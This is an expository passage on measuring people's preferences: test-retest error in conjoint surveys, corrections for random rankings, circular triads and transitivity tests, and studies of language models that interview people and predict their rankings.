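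They also tested whether people change their answers because different considerations are on their minds each time. In five tests, some respondents saw the same prompt, such as one suggesting that politicians' age matters, before both versions of the question. If shifting considerations were a major cause, the prompts should have made answers more stable, but they made almost no difference to stability. They did have some influence on what people chose. The prompt about age, for example, shifted the first choice by 11 percentage points.

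Jenke and King's most direct evidence that people decide partly at random comes from a test in which participants split their votes despite knowing which candidate was probably better. Across eight versions of the test, including some that first quizzed participants on the instructions, an average of 50.5% did not vote as a consistent maximiser would.

Indifference is another possible cause. Answers changed more often when the candidates had more attributes in common, but about 20% changed even when the candidates differed on all six. Jenke and King conclude that indifference can't explain most of the instability. This doesn't quite follow, since voters can be indifferent between candidates who differ on everything, for example if they prefer one candidate's party and education but the other's age and character.

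Clayton and colleagues looked for the same effect and found little sign of it. They had people choose between news articles in 48 combinations of source and headline, then repeated the experiment with a second sample. Only two combinations had unusual repeatability in both samples. But with 50 to 100 people per combination, they could have detected only large differences.

### From changed answers to wrong answers

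The choices between candidates are an example of a *conjoint survey*, in which people choose between two profiles whose attributes the researcher draws at random. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies on subjects such as housing developments, climate agreements and immigration. People made five choices and then saw the first one again with the profiles on opposite sides. Between 73.0% and 80.7% chose the same profile both times, depending on the study, with an average of 77%.

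In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues repeated the questions after about a week. People gave the same answer to 79.5% of the conjoint questions, compared with 86.7% to 97.4% for three ordinary questions about party and policy. The conjoint figure was no lower after a week than after a few minutes, which suggests that forgetting and changes of mind made little difference. People seem to find it harder to weigh several attributes at once than to state a general opinion. For example, a library visitor might always say she values quiet, but still hesitate between a quiet room with poor lighting and a noisier one with good desks.

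If 23% of answers change, the share of wrong answers is smaller, because it takes only one wrong answer to produce a change. Suppose each person has a true preference and reports the opposite with probability *e*, independently each time. The two answers match if both are right, with probability (1 − *e*)², or both are wrong, with probability *e*². So

share of matching answers = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*).

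If 75% of answers match, *e* is about 15%. If 77% match, it is about 13%.

This calculation assumes that everyone has the same error rate. Suppose instead that 46% of people toss a coin every time and the rest never make a mistake. Half of the coin-tossers would change their answer the second time, so 23% of people would change their answer, as before. But half of the coin-tossers' answers would be wrong, so the overall error rate would be 23%, not 13%. Asking twice can't distinguish these cases, because a coin-tosser gives the same answer twice half the time. Asking a third and fourth time would help, since coin-tossers would keep changing their answers while the others never would.

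Error rates differ between people. Clayton and colleagues found that some groups, often including younger people and men, gave consistently less repeatable answers than others. They recommend estimating a separate error rate for each group a researcher wants to compare.

Random errors also distort averages. Suppose 80% of visitors prefer longer hours to more desks, and 15% of answers are wrong. Then 68% of visitors correctly report preferring longer hours, and another 3% report it by mistake, so the survey shows 71%. Asking more people makes that 71% more precise but brings it no closer to 80%. A researcher can correct it by subtracting the error rate, *e*, and dividing by 1 − 2*e*, which gives (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.80.

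When Clayton and colleagues applied such corrections to comparisons between groups in the eight studies, about 82% of the differences grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. One of the original studies reported that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but the corrected estimates showed that Democrats were more opposed.

A conjoint survey can be used to estimate repeatability even if nobody saw the same question twice. Two questions that share most of their attributes should usually get the same answer, and agreement should fall as more attributes differ. Clayton and colleagues drew a straight line through the agreement rates and extended it back to zero differences, where the two questions would be identical. In one of the eight studies, which used seven attributes, the pairs of questions differed on three to seven of them. In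 all eight, the estimate was close to what they found by repeating a question. The method relies on the line staying straight where there are no data.

### Careless rankings in a single sitting

Repeating a question can miss one kind of carelessness. Someone who ranks items in the order they appear on the form will give the same ranking twice if the form stays the same. A test-retest study would score that ranking as perfectly repeatable, although it gives no information about what the person wants.

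In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Atsusaka and Kim (2025) asked 1,082 American adults to rank options "by importance", but left every option blank and told people to answer however they liked. With three blanks, 67.8% ranked them from top to bottom, compared with the 16.7% expected if all six possible orders were equally common. With four blanks, 57.9% did so, compared with an expected 4.2%. Because the options had no content to consider, the results show what careless rankings look like but don't measure how common they are in real surveys.

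To estimate how often people rank items without considering what they are, Atsusaka and Kim combine two changes to the survey. The first is to show each person the items in a random order. If someone then ranks four items only by their position in the list, such as from top to bottom or in a zigzag, all 24 possible rankings are equally likely.

Randomising the order prevents careless people from favouring whichever item the researcher listed first. But their rankings remain in the data and make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose careful respondents give an item an average rank of 1.5 out of 4, while 30% of respondents rank at random. Random ranks average 2.5, so the item's average across all respondents will be 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.8. To correct for this, a researcher needs to know what share of people ranked at random.

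The second change provides an estimate of that number. Just before or after the real question, people answer an *anchor question*, a similar ranking task with a known correct answer. Atsusaka and Kim asked people to rank four communities from smallest to largest: household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state. Call the share of random answers *r* and the share of correct answers *c*. The method assumes that everyone who answers carefully gets the order right. Those who answer at random get it right one time in 24. Therefore

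*c* = (1 − *r*) + *r*/24,

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − 1/24).

If 75% of people answer correctly, *r* is 0.25/0.958, or about 26%. This is slightly more than the 25% who answered incorrectly, because a few people who answered at random happened to be right. With three items, lucky guesses are more common, and 75% correct would mean that 30% of answers were random.

The last step is to subtract the random answers from the results. Suppose 40% of visitors rank longer hours first among four improvements, and *r*, the share of visitors who rank at random, is 26%. Random rankings would put longer hours first a quarter of the time. Among careful visitors, the share is therefore (0.40 − 0.26 × 0.25)/0.74, or about 45%. The same formula works for average ranks and for the share of people who place one item above another.

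In Atsusaka and Kim's survey, 754 of the 1,082 respondents (69.7%) ranked the communities correctly, which implies that 31.6% of answers were random. The main question asked people to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. In the uncorrected data, party seemed about as important as race. After the correction, few people ranked party first, and the gap in average rank between party and gender grew by about half.

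The correction assumes that as many people answer at random on the real question as on the anchor. This could be wrong in either direction. Some people may have taken the anchor for a trick question, or read it carefully but ranked from largest to smallest, and the formula counts their mistakes as random answers. Others may know that a household is smaller than a state but not know how to rank race against religion, so they would pass the anchor and guess on the real question.

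Atsusaka and Kim advise making the anchor question as similar as possible to the real one in length, subject and format. When it's unclear whether an anchor answer is wrong, they prefer to count it as correct, because correcting too little is safer than exaggerating people's preferences.

The identity question offers a rough check on the estimate that 31.6% of people ranked at random. When the order of items is random, careful people should use every position pattern equally often, so they should rank straight down or straight up the form 8.3% of the time. These two patterns made up 15.5% of answers to the identity question. How much random answering this implies depends on how often careless people use them. In the test with blank options, the two patterns made up about 63% of answers. If careless people used them that often in the identity question, about 13% of people ranked their identities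 at random. Among people who got the anchor wrong, the patterns made up only about 20% of answers, which would put the share at around 60%. The 31.6% estimate lies within this range, but the patterns can't confirm it.

Another approach is to remove everyone who fails an attention check, but this works only if the same people are careless throughout the survey. Atsusaka and Kim found a correlation of only 0.25 between two attention checks in their survey. Removing people on that basis would discard many careful rankings and keep many careless ones. The anchor method assumes only that the share of random answers stays the same, even if different people are distracted at different moments.

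The corrected results describe only people who ranked carefully. Whether they also apply to people who answered at random depends on why those people did so. If they misread the instructions, their preferences may resemble everyone else's, in which case the corrected results apply to them too. If they guessed because they didn't care about the order, the uncorrected averages already describe the whole population accurately, since random rankings correctly represent people with no preference.

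An anchor question can't show which individuals guessed. The library visitor might order household, neighbourhood, city and state correctly and then guess about carpet and the printer. Asking her to make some choices twice would give direct evidence about her, but a short interview has time for only a few repeats. If she compared ten close pairs twice and reversed two of them, her long-run reversal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

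## Whether a person's pairwise choices fit into one order

A person's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Three choices that break this rule, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, form a *circular triad*. The woman who compared three flats, two at a time, made choices of this kind. A researcher can look for circular triads after asking about each pair only once, but one answer per pair can't show whether a triad came from a slip or passing change of mind, or from a way of choosing that is itself circular.

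### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed how to count circular triads from the number of times each item wins. In any three items that are not circular, exactly one beats the other two. An item with *a* wins is therefore the top item in C(a,2) triples, one for each pair of items it beat. Taking these away from the total number of triples leaves the circular ones:

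d = C(n,3) − sum of C(aᵢ,2),

where n is the number of items, aᵢ is the number of wins of item i, and C(n,3) is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. Their *coefficient of consistence* is 1 − d/d_max. The largest possible count, d_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient is 1 if there are no circular triads and 0 if there are as many as possible.

Suppose the visitor compares five improvements in all ten pairs, and the improvements win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times. The sum is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7. Five improvements form ten triples, so 10 − 7 = 3 are circular. At most five could be circular, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

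That is about as consistent as coin-tossing would be. The three choices within a triple can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so coin-tossing produces 2.5 circular triads out of ten on average. Five items are also too few to reliably tell consistent choices from random ones. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, 120 contain no circular triads, so someone who tossed a coin for every choice would look perfectly consistent 12% of the time. With eight items this would happen about once in 6,700 times, and the 28 comparisons would take the visitor less than three minutes.

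The choice of pairs also matters. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the coefficient from a random sample of pairs, using only triples whose three pairs are all in the sample. This works well with hundreds of items and 40% of the pairs. It would fail in a short interview, because 55 random pairs from the library's 1,225 would contain fewer than two complete triples on average. If she instead compared every pair among eleven improvements, she would still make 55 comparisons, but they would contain 165 complete triples.

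The number of circular triads is a crude measure of how far someone is from having an order. The University of Tübingen's software documentation page *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency* includes an example from the 1940 article. A dog chose between six foods, two at a time, and produced five circular triads out of a possible eight, which is the average for random choice. Four of the five involve the same choice, apple over meat. If the dog had chosen the meat instead, only one circular triad would remain and the coefficient would rise from 0.375 to 0.875.

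Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give a more extreme case, in which a person's pairwise choices among 102 items fit one order except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one circular triad if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are first and last.

The choice of items affects the coefficient too. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if items are equally spaced in quality and the usual noise model holds, the coefficient approaches 1 as the list grows, because mistakes happen almost entirely between near neighbours. Adding improvements that everyone loves or hates would therefore make the visitor look more consistent, as well as more repeatable. A count of triples can also miss inconsistency altogether. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found in simulations that Kendall and Babington Smith's test often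 missed data that fitted no single scale, while a method that combined all the comparisons did much better.

The original count also assumes that people never declare a tie. If ties mean that two items are equally good, a person who ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C is also inconsistent. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads among four items from two to four, so coefficients from surveys with a "no preference" button are not comparable to those from surveys without one.

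### Treating inconsistency as noise

A person can have an order and still produce a few circular triads. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the impression an item makes on someone varies from moment to moment around a most common value. A person who compares two samples of handwriting many times will occasionally prefer the one she usually finds worse. This happens more often when the two are close, so how often she picks each one shows how far apart they are.

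In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, impressions of all the items vary equally and independently, following a normal distribution. The distance between two items is √2 × z, where z is the point on the standard normal curve with the observed share of choices below it. If the visitor picks longer hours over desks 76% of the time, z is 0.71 and the distance is 1. If she also picks desks over carpet 76% of the time, longer hours must be 2 units above carpet, and she should pick them over carpet 92% of the time.

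The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve, in which the distance is the logarithm of the odds, and predicts 91%. In both models, a person with steady underlying values will sometimes make circular choices. With Thurstone's numbers, if the visitor compared each pair of these three improvements once, her choices would form a circular triad about 10% of the time.

The distances come entirely from the inconsistency. If she picked longer hours over desks every time, the researcher would know that longer hours rank higher, but not by how much. Researchers who have only one answer per pair from each person usually combine many people's answers. Thurstone derived the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times, and warned that applying it to a group also requires assuming that the group is not divided into camps with different prejudices. The combined scale describes visitors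 in general, and any one of them may have a different order.

Neither model can be used to show that a person's preferences are transitive, because both assume it. Each item has a single value, and the item with the higher value wins more than half the time, so a person's usual choices can't form a circle. Suppose someone always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Each item wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same value and puts the chance of each choice at 50%, even though the person always chooses the same way.

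### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such preferences in the laboratory. He started from a rule that an employer might sensibly use. She cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so she ignores differences of up to three IQ points and goes by experience instead. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126 and have worked for six, four and two years. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because each has more experience than the next, but she prefers the third to the first because the third's IQ is six points higher.

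Tversky designed five gambles to encourage the same pattern. The first, *a*, offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each of the next four had a slightly better chance and a slightly smaller prize, ending with *e*, an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed prizes as numbers but chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance easy to ignore. He tested 18 Harvard students, selected the eight who seemed inclined to make circular choices, and had them choose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times over five weeks.

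Six of the eight participants did so. The first preferred each gamble to the next one down the list in 75% to 85% of choices, but preferred *e* to *a* in 85%. Another said he chose by the prize when the difference in odds was small and by the odds when it was large. Asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a participant chose it more than half the time. He tested whether these majority preferences were transitive, a condition called *weak stochastic transitivity*, and rejected it for five of the eight participants. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne used the correct statistical distribution and found only one significant violation.

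Regenwetter and colleagues also object to the test itself. They describe an academic adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always prefers to meet a student at the nearest of three places. Her order is ABC on the first day, BCA on the second and CAB on the third. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her majority preferences form a circle, although she has a consistent order each day.

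They therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive orders, with any order allowed at any moment. If P(AB) is the share of times the person picks A over B, every three items must satisfy

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

With up to five items, meeting this condition for every triple is enough to guarantee that some mixture fits. The two tests can disagree in either direction:

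| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority preferences transitive? | Could be a mixture of orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 76% | 92% | yes | yes |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | no | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | yes | no |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | no | no |

In the third row, the person ranks both A above B and B above C on at least 80% of occasions, so A must rank above C at least that often.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's data, six of the eight participants broke the condition, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin, and another was borderline. The first participant, for example, broke it by only two choices out of 20. Any order that puts *e* above *a* must also reverse at least one of the four neighbouring pairs. The participant reversed those pairs 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the time, so a mixture of orders could put *e* above *a* at most 75% of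 the time, or in 15 choices out of 20. The participant chose *e* over *a* 17 times.

A mixture can therefore explain these choices, but only a strange one. To get near 75%, the participant would have to hold orders such as *c d e a b* most of the time, which puts *b* last even though it is almost the same gamble as the favourite, *c*. The rule the other participant described is a simpler explanation. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also account for the data.

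Regenwetter and colleagues have stronger evidence on how common such preferences are. They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes and two new sets, one with prizes such as film rentals. Only two of the 54 sets of choices significantly violated the condition, fewer than the test would wrongly flag by chance. Both came from the same student, though, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for them. In simulations, the test caught 77% of violations, but they drew these at random from all possible patterns, and slight violations would be harder to detect.

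The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Tversky wrote that he was asking whether anyone could be led into reliable circles, and under what conditions, rather than whether people's preferences are generally transitive. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, also designed lotteries to produce circles, and found that circles could be the most common pattern even after considering transitive explanations. Three simple lotteries illustrate the mathematical curiosity they used. One pays 2, 4 or 9, another 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7, with each amount equally likely. The first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a circle, for much the same reason as the woman who chose each flat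 by counting its advantages.

More ordinary choices tend to fit into one order. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, had people choose between goods and sums of money. People made some inconsistent choices, but the data supported transitivity and the individual orders were highly reliable. Library improvements are probably closer to these goods than to Tversky's gambles, although they differ on several attributes at once.

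Tversky and Regenwetter needed 20 answers per pair, too many for any short interview. A program from the U.S. Forest Service uses a check that needs fewer answers. After a person has compared all the pairs, the program repeats those where her choice conflicts with her overall order, mixed with ten randomly chosen pairs where her choice fits it. If the conflicting choices were mistakes, she will usually correct them the second time. If she repeats them as reliably as her choices on the other ten pairs, they probably reflect how she really chooses.

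Some early conflicts may also disappear with practice. *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods* reports that people became faster and more consistent as they worked through a random sequence of pairs, which suggests their preferences were imprecise at the start. A ten-minute interview may end before people's choices become more consistent.

### Consistent answers that don't repeat

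Someone who compares written proposals for the library and always picks the longer one will never produce a circular triad, and she will give the same answers next month. But her choices don't show which proposal she wants the library to adopt.

A person's choices can also be consistent but not repeatable, or the reverse, and the man in the canteen and the woman with the flats are an example of each.

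Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this split in three small language models that chose which of two homeless households or emergency patients should get help first. Llama had the highest coefficient of consistence in all four datasets. Qwen had the lowest in three of them, yet its final rankings agreed most closely between two runs in all four. The runs used different random samples of pairs, so this agreement depends on both how steadily the model answered and how well the ranking method handled missing pairs.

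A ranked list cannot contain circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so converting the list into pairs always gives a coefficient of exactly 1. The same is true of scores out of 100, apart from ties. A researcher who wants to know whether people's preferences fit into one order has to ask about pairs directly.

### Pairwise choice compared with rating and ranking

Shah and colleagues tested whether pairwise choices are also more accurate. For each of seven tasks they recruited 100 online workers and assigned them at random either to compare pairs of items or to give each item a number. They then turned the numbers into pairwise choices by comparing consecutive answers, and counted the errors:

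| Task | Errors, pairwise | Errors, from numbers | Median time, pairwise | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
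| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Pairwise choice was faster in every task and had fewer errors in all but one. But the first five tasks have correct answers, which preferences don't have. For taglines and search results, Shah and colleagues counted disagreements between workers as errors, even though two people who like different taglines may both be reporting their tastes accurately. These two tasks are the closest to ranking library improvements, and pairwise choice had no clear advantage in accuracy on them.

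The comparison also doesn't account for how many pairs the answers put in order. Ten scores imply an order for all 45 pairs among ten items, while ten pairwise choices directly order only ten pairs. Shah and colleagues partly addressed this by combining answers from groups of five workers into rankings for three of the tasks. In all three, the rankings from pairwise choices were closer to the true order than those from scores, with a tau of 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling mistakes.

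An experiment on student services, such as tutoring and financial support, had a different result. University students were randomly assigned to rate the services, rank them, divide a fixed number of points among them, or compare a reduced set of pairs. The first three methods performed about equally well on precision, reliability and fit to the Bradley-Terry model, and the reduced pairs did slightly worse. Asking about fewer pairs saves time but collects less information, so this result doesn't show that the individual choices were worse. It does suggest that a researcher with only a few minutes should not expect a handful of pairs to outperform a simple rating or ranking.

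The format may also change what people prefer. Tversky argued that people tend to judge each option as a whole when they see options one at a time, while a display that lines up the options' attributes encourages them to compare one attribute after another. He proved that with three or more attributes, adding up such comparisons guarantees transitive choices only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. Someone who barely considers small differences in cost but worries a great deal about large ones could therefore prefer improvement A to B, B to C, and C to A when comparing them side by side, but still give each a sensible score when she sees it alone.

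## From a short interview to a predicted ranking

Either a person or a language model can interview the library visitor. A model then reads the transcript, or a shorter profile drawn from it, and predicts how she would rank all fifty improvements. It either scores each improvement and sorts them by score, or compares them two at a time and ranks them by number of wins.

Each step can lose information. The interviewer may never mention printing. The visitor may say she values quiet without saying how many opening hours she would give up for it. A profile may include "values quiet" but omit her remark that she usually wears headphones. The model may miss a remark in a long transcript or draw the wrong conclusion from it. If it scores fifty improvements from 1 to 10, at least 100 of the 1,225 pairs will tie. If it compares pairs instead, its choices may form circular triads, in which A is chosen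 over B, B over C, and C over A.

The model also fills gaps with its general knowledge of what library users want. The finished list looks just as complete whether desks rank above carpet because of what she said or because of this general knowledge. To find out what the interview contributed, researchers can compare the result with a *pooled baseline*, a prediction based only on what people in general prefer.

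### Letting a model ask the questions

Having a language model run the interview largely goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Until then, people had mostly told models what they wanted by labelling examples or writing a description, and both leave out details. For example, someone who says she likes articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve her own serve. With GATE, the model uses each answer to choose its next question. Li and colleagues tried open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking.

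In their experiments, 388 people spent five minutes either answering questions from the model GPT-4 or using one of the older methods. The topics were which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person then answered new yes-or-no questions on the same topic, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of a "yes". An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

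The model's questions often drew out more useful information than written descriptions or labelled examples, and people found answering them less work. However, each combination of topic and method had only 20 to 30 participants, and GPT-4 never had to rank a person's options. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. That helps people write instructions, but it also means the interview may have changed what they wanted.

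A model's questions can be fluent but not useful. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, a proposal without experiments, argues that a model told to interview someone may simply imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst, because its training data contain few examples of efficient interviews. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, found a related problem in tests with simulated users. Each task, such as a medical question, had 20 to 30 features that a user might care about in the answer, and each user cared about two to four. When the researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for the quality of its final answer, it drifted towards a fixed list of questions. On mathematics problems, it asked every user the same ones.

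Their own method, Pep, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks five questions and predicts the rest. Its answers scored 80.8% for fit with the users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the learned links between preferences. In the library example, if a model had learned that visitors who want quiet usually want more desks, it could place desks in the ranking without asking about them. Adapting the questions to each user saved only about one more question per conversation. The test used simulated users, who answer from a fixed profile, so it leaves out people who misunderstand a question or make up an answer on the spot.

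### Whether follow-up questions improve predictions

A longer interview is another way to fill the gaps. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with each participant for two hours, then gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered surveys in each person's place. The participants repeated the surveys two weeks later, and the model reproduced their answers at a large fraction of the rate at which they reproduced their own. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) reports that the study had 1,052 participants and describes a later personality interview that took only about 34 minutes.

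Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, raise two objections to this result. The interviews covered many of the same subjects as the surveys, such as political views and family background, so the model may have been repeating answers more than predicting them. Park and colleagues did screen the questions of one survey, the General Social Survey, for overlap with the interview. The study also had no comparison group without follow-up questions, so it can't show whether a responsive interviewer makes any difference.

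Deng and colleagues tested this with American homeowners. They randomly assigned 139 people to an interview with an AI moderator that asked follow-up questions, and 154 to fixed questions on the same topics. Both sessions took about 30 minutes and covered replacing windows and doors and one particular brand. People interviewed by the AI moderator spoke for 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 for those given fixed questions, and covered 7.3 of nine themes about their purchase instead of 5.9.

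The researchers then built a *digital twin* of each participant, a language model instructed to answer as that person would. One version received only demographic information, such as age, education and income. The full version also received the interview and some questionnaires on traits such as price-consciousness. The twins predicted how participants would rate two advertising mailers and two commercials, and how they would rank two sets of three marketing claims. None of these had come up in the interviews.

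| Measure | AI interview: demographics only | AI interview: full twin | Fixed questions: demographics only | Fixed questions: full twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating accuracy (1 = no error) | 0.731 | 0.743 | 0.726 | 0.742 |
| Tau-b for ratings | 0.030 | 0.197 | 0.023 | 0.202 |
| Tau for ranked claims | 0.314 | 0.345 | 0.260 | 0.344 |

The full twins were about equally accurate after both kinds of interview. The follow-ups uncovered more distinct customer needs (238 across all the interviews, against 188), but these additional needs did not improve the predictions.

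In the table, tau-b, a version of tau adjusted for ties, compares orderings of people. For a statement such as "This mailer grabs my attention", it measures whether the participants who agreed most had the twins that agreed most. Deng and colleagues could use only 12 of the 20 statements, because on the other eight all the participants or all the twins gave the same rating in at least one sample or resample. The table's other tau measure, for claims, compares each participant's order of three claims with their twin's order, which is closer to the library's problem.

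This explains why demographics alone could produce a tau of 0.26 to 0.31 for claims and a tau-b of almost zero. If most homeowners find the same claim attractive, a twin can do well by predicting the popular order for everybody, even if it can't tell one homeowner from another. Most of the full twins' success on the claims may therefore come from predicting what homeowners in general like. When tau is converted into pairwise agreement, the full twins ordered 67% of the pairs correctly, against 63% to 66% for twins with only demographics.

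The gain on claims was statistically significant with fixed questions but not with the AI moderator. However, the AI-moderated group's demographic twins happened to start from a higher score, and the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with another model, GPT-5-mini, the gain was significant in both groups. Some of the gain may come from the trait questionnaires, which only the full twins received.

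Deng and colleagues traced the errors to two sources. First, the interviews missed relevant information, and participants often explained their responses with considerations that had never come up. Second, the twins reasoned differently from the people they represented. One 72-year-old participant cared about drafts and did not mind whether a window would last another 30 years, but the twin ranked durability first, explaining that "at this stage in my life, I want things that last". Twins also gave more analytical explanations than people did, especially for mailers and commercials, where people tended to report a gut reaction.

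A language model rated both sources of error from 0 to 4. Tau on the claims was 0.12 higher for each extra point on how much of a participant's explanation had a basis in the interview, and 0.34 higher for each extra point on how closely the twin's reasoning resembled the participant's. The second figure doesn't show that teaching twins to reason differently would improve their rankings, because a twin that happens to put the right claim first will usually give a similar explanation too.

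When the researchers gave each twin in the AI group the participant's response to one similar item, rating accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787. Tau for the claims rose only from 0.348 to 0.370, which could be chance. It reached 0.611 when they gave the twin the participant's own explanation of the ranking it had to predict. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that individual responses are hard to predict. But the form had asked participants only why they put one claim first. A twin that copied that first choice and guessed the order of the other two would average a tau of 0.67.

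Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, got a less encouraging result. A language model interviewed 46 adults about their lives for an hour, with ten open questions and three to five follow-ups. Participants then answered 25 dilemmas, such as how to divide money or whether to sacrifice one person to save several. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly from the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7% of the time. Follow-ups again made no detectable difference. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed extra questions, accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

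Su and colleagues then had a second language model look for the cause of each error. In 85% of cases it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual answer over the alternatives. The interviews did contain some information about personality, since they raised the model's success in identifying participants' Myers-Briggs type from 33% to 54%. But knowing that someone is conscientious evidently doesn't help much in predicting which of two obligations she will put first. Some of the missing evidence may never have existed, because some people would have answered differently a month later.

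### Describing preferences and making choices

An interviewer could also spend the ten minutes asking the visitor to choose between actual improvements. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared choices with descriptions in an experiment on gambling. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions and could look back at their choices. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, and the researchers checked how many of these the model, Claude Opus 4.5, predicted correctly.

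With no information about the participant, the model was right 65% of the time. A written description raised this to 71%, and the 13 earlier choices raised it to 74%. Two choices matched the average performance of a description if they were difficult, meaning the lotteries had similar average values, or if they were designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices gave only 68%. Nearly everyone chooses the same way when one lottery is obviously better, so easy choices do little to distinguish people.

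A written description can carry almost as much information as the choices. When Claude wrote the description from a participant's 13 choices, accuracy was 73%. Its descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own averaged 239. Descriptions written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's own. The main difficulty therefore seems to be putting preferences into words. An interviewer might help with that, but Ellis and Huang did not test one, so their result is stronger evidence against one-off descriptions than against interviews.

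Choices gave more accurate predictions for 46% of participants, descriptions were more accurate for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which method was more accurate for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance.

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, report a more favourable result for interviews. Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and answered 35 questions from an AI interviewer about their tastes. A system combining a language model with an image-recognition model then predicted their ratings of 45 photographs that the researchers had held back. Its average error was 0.549 points, smaller than the average difference between two ratings that the same participant gave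 a photograph more than two weeks apart. Other participants, who studied a person's ratings and interview before predicting, did worst, and their predictions erred towards their own tastes.

Predicting a person's first rating better than their own second rating does is less remarkable than it sounds, because the second rating also contains random error, while a good prediction can be close to the average rating the person would give if asked repeatedly. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, a perfect prediction of that average would miss the first rating by 71% as much, on average, as the second rating does.

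The interview also contributed little to the system's success. The system had learned from the person's ratings of the other 255 photographs as well, and removing the interview changed its error by only 0.003 points on a four-point range, to 0.552. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because the system was significantly better than an image model alone only when it had the interview data. But two almost identical results, like these, can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

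### What differs between the tasks

The results look less contradictory when the information is set beside the task:

| Study | Information about the person | Prediction | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | one-hour interview | answers to dilemmas | 39.2% correct | 40.0% correct |
| Deng and colleagues | fixed questions and trait questionnaires | order of three claims | tau 0.260 | tau 0.344 |
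| Ellis and Huang | written description | choices between lotteries | 65% correct | 71% correct |
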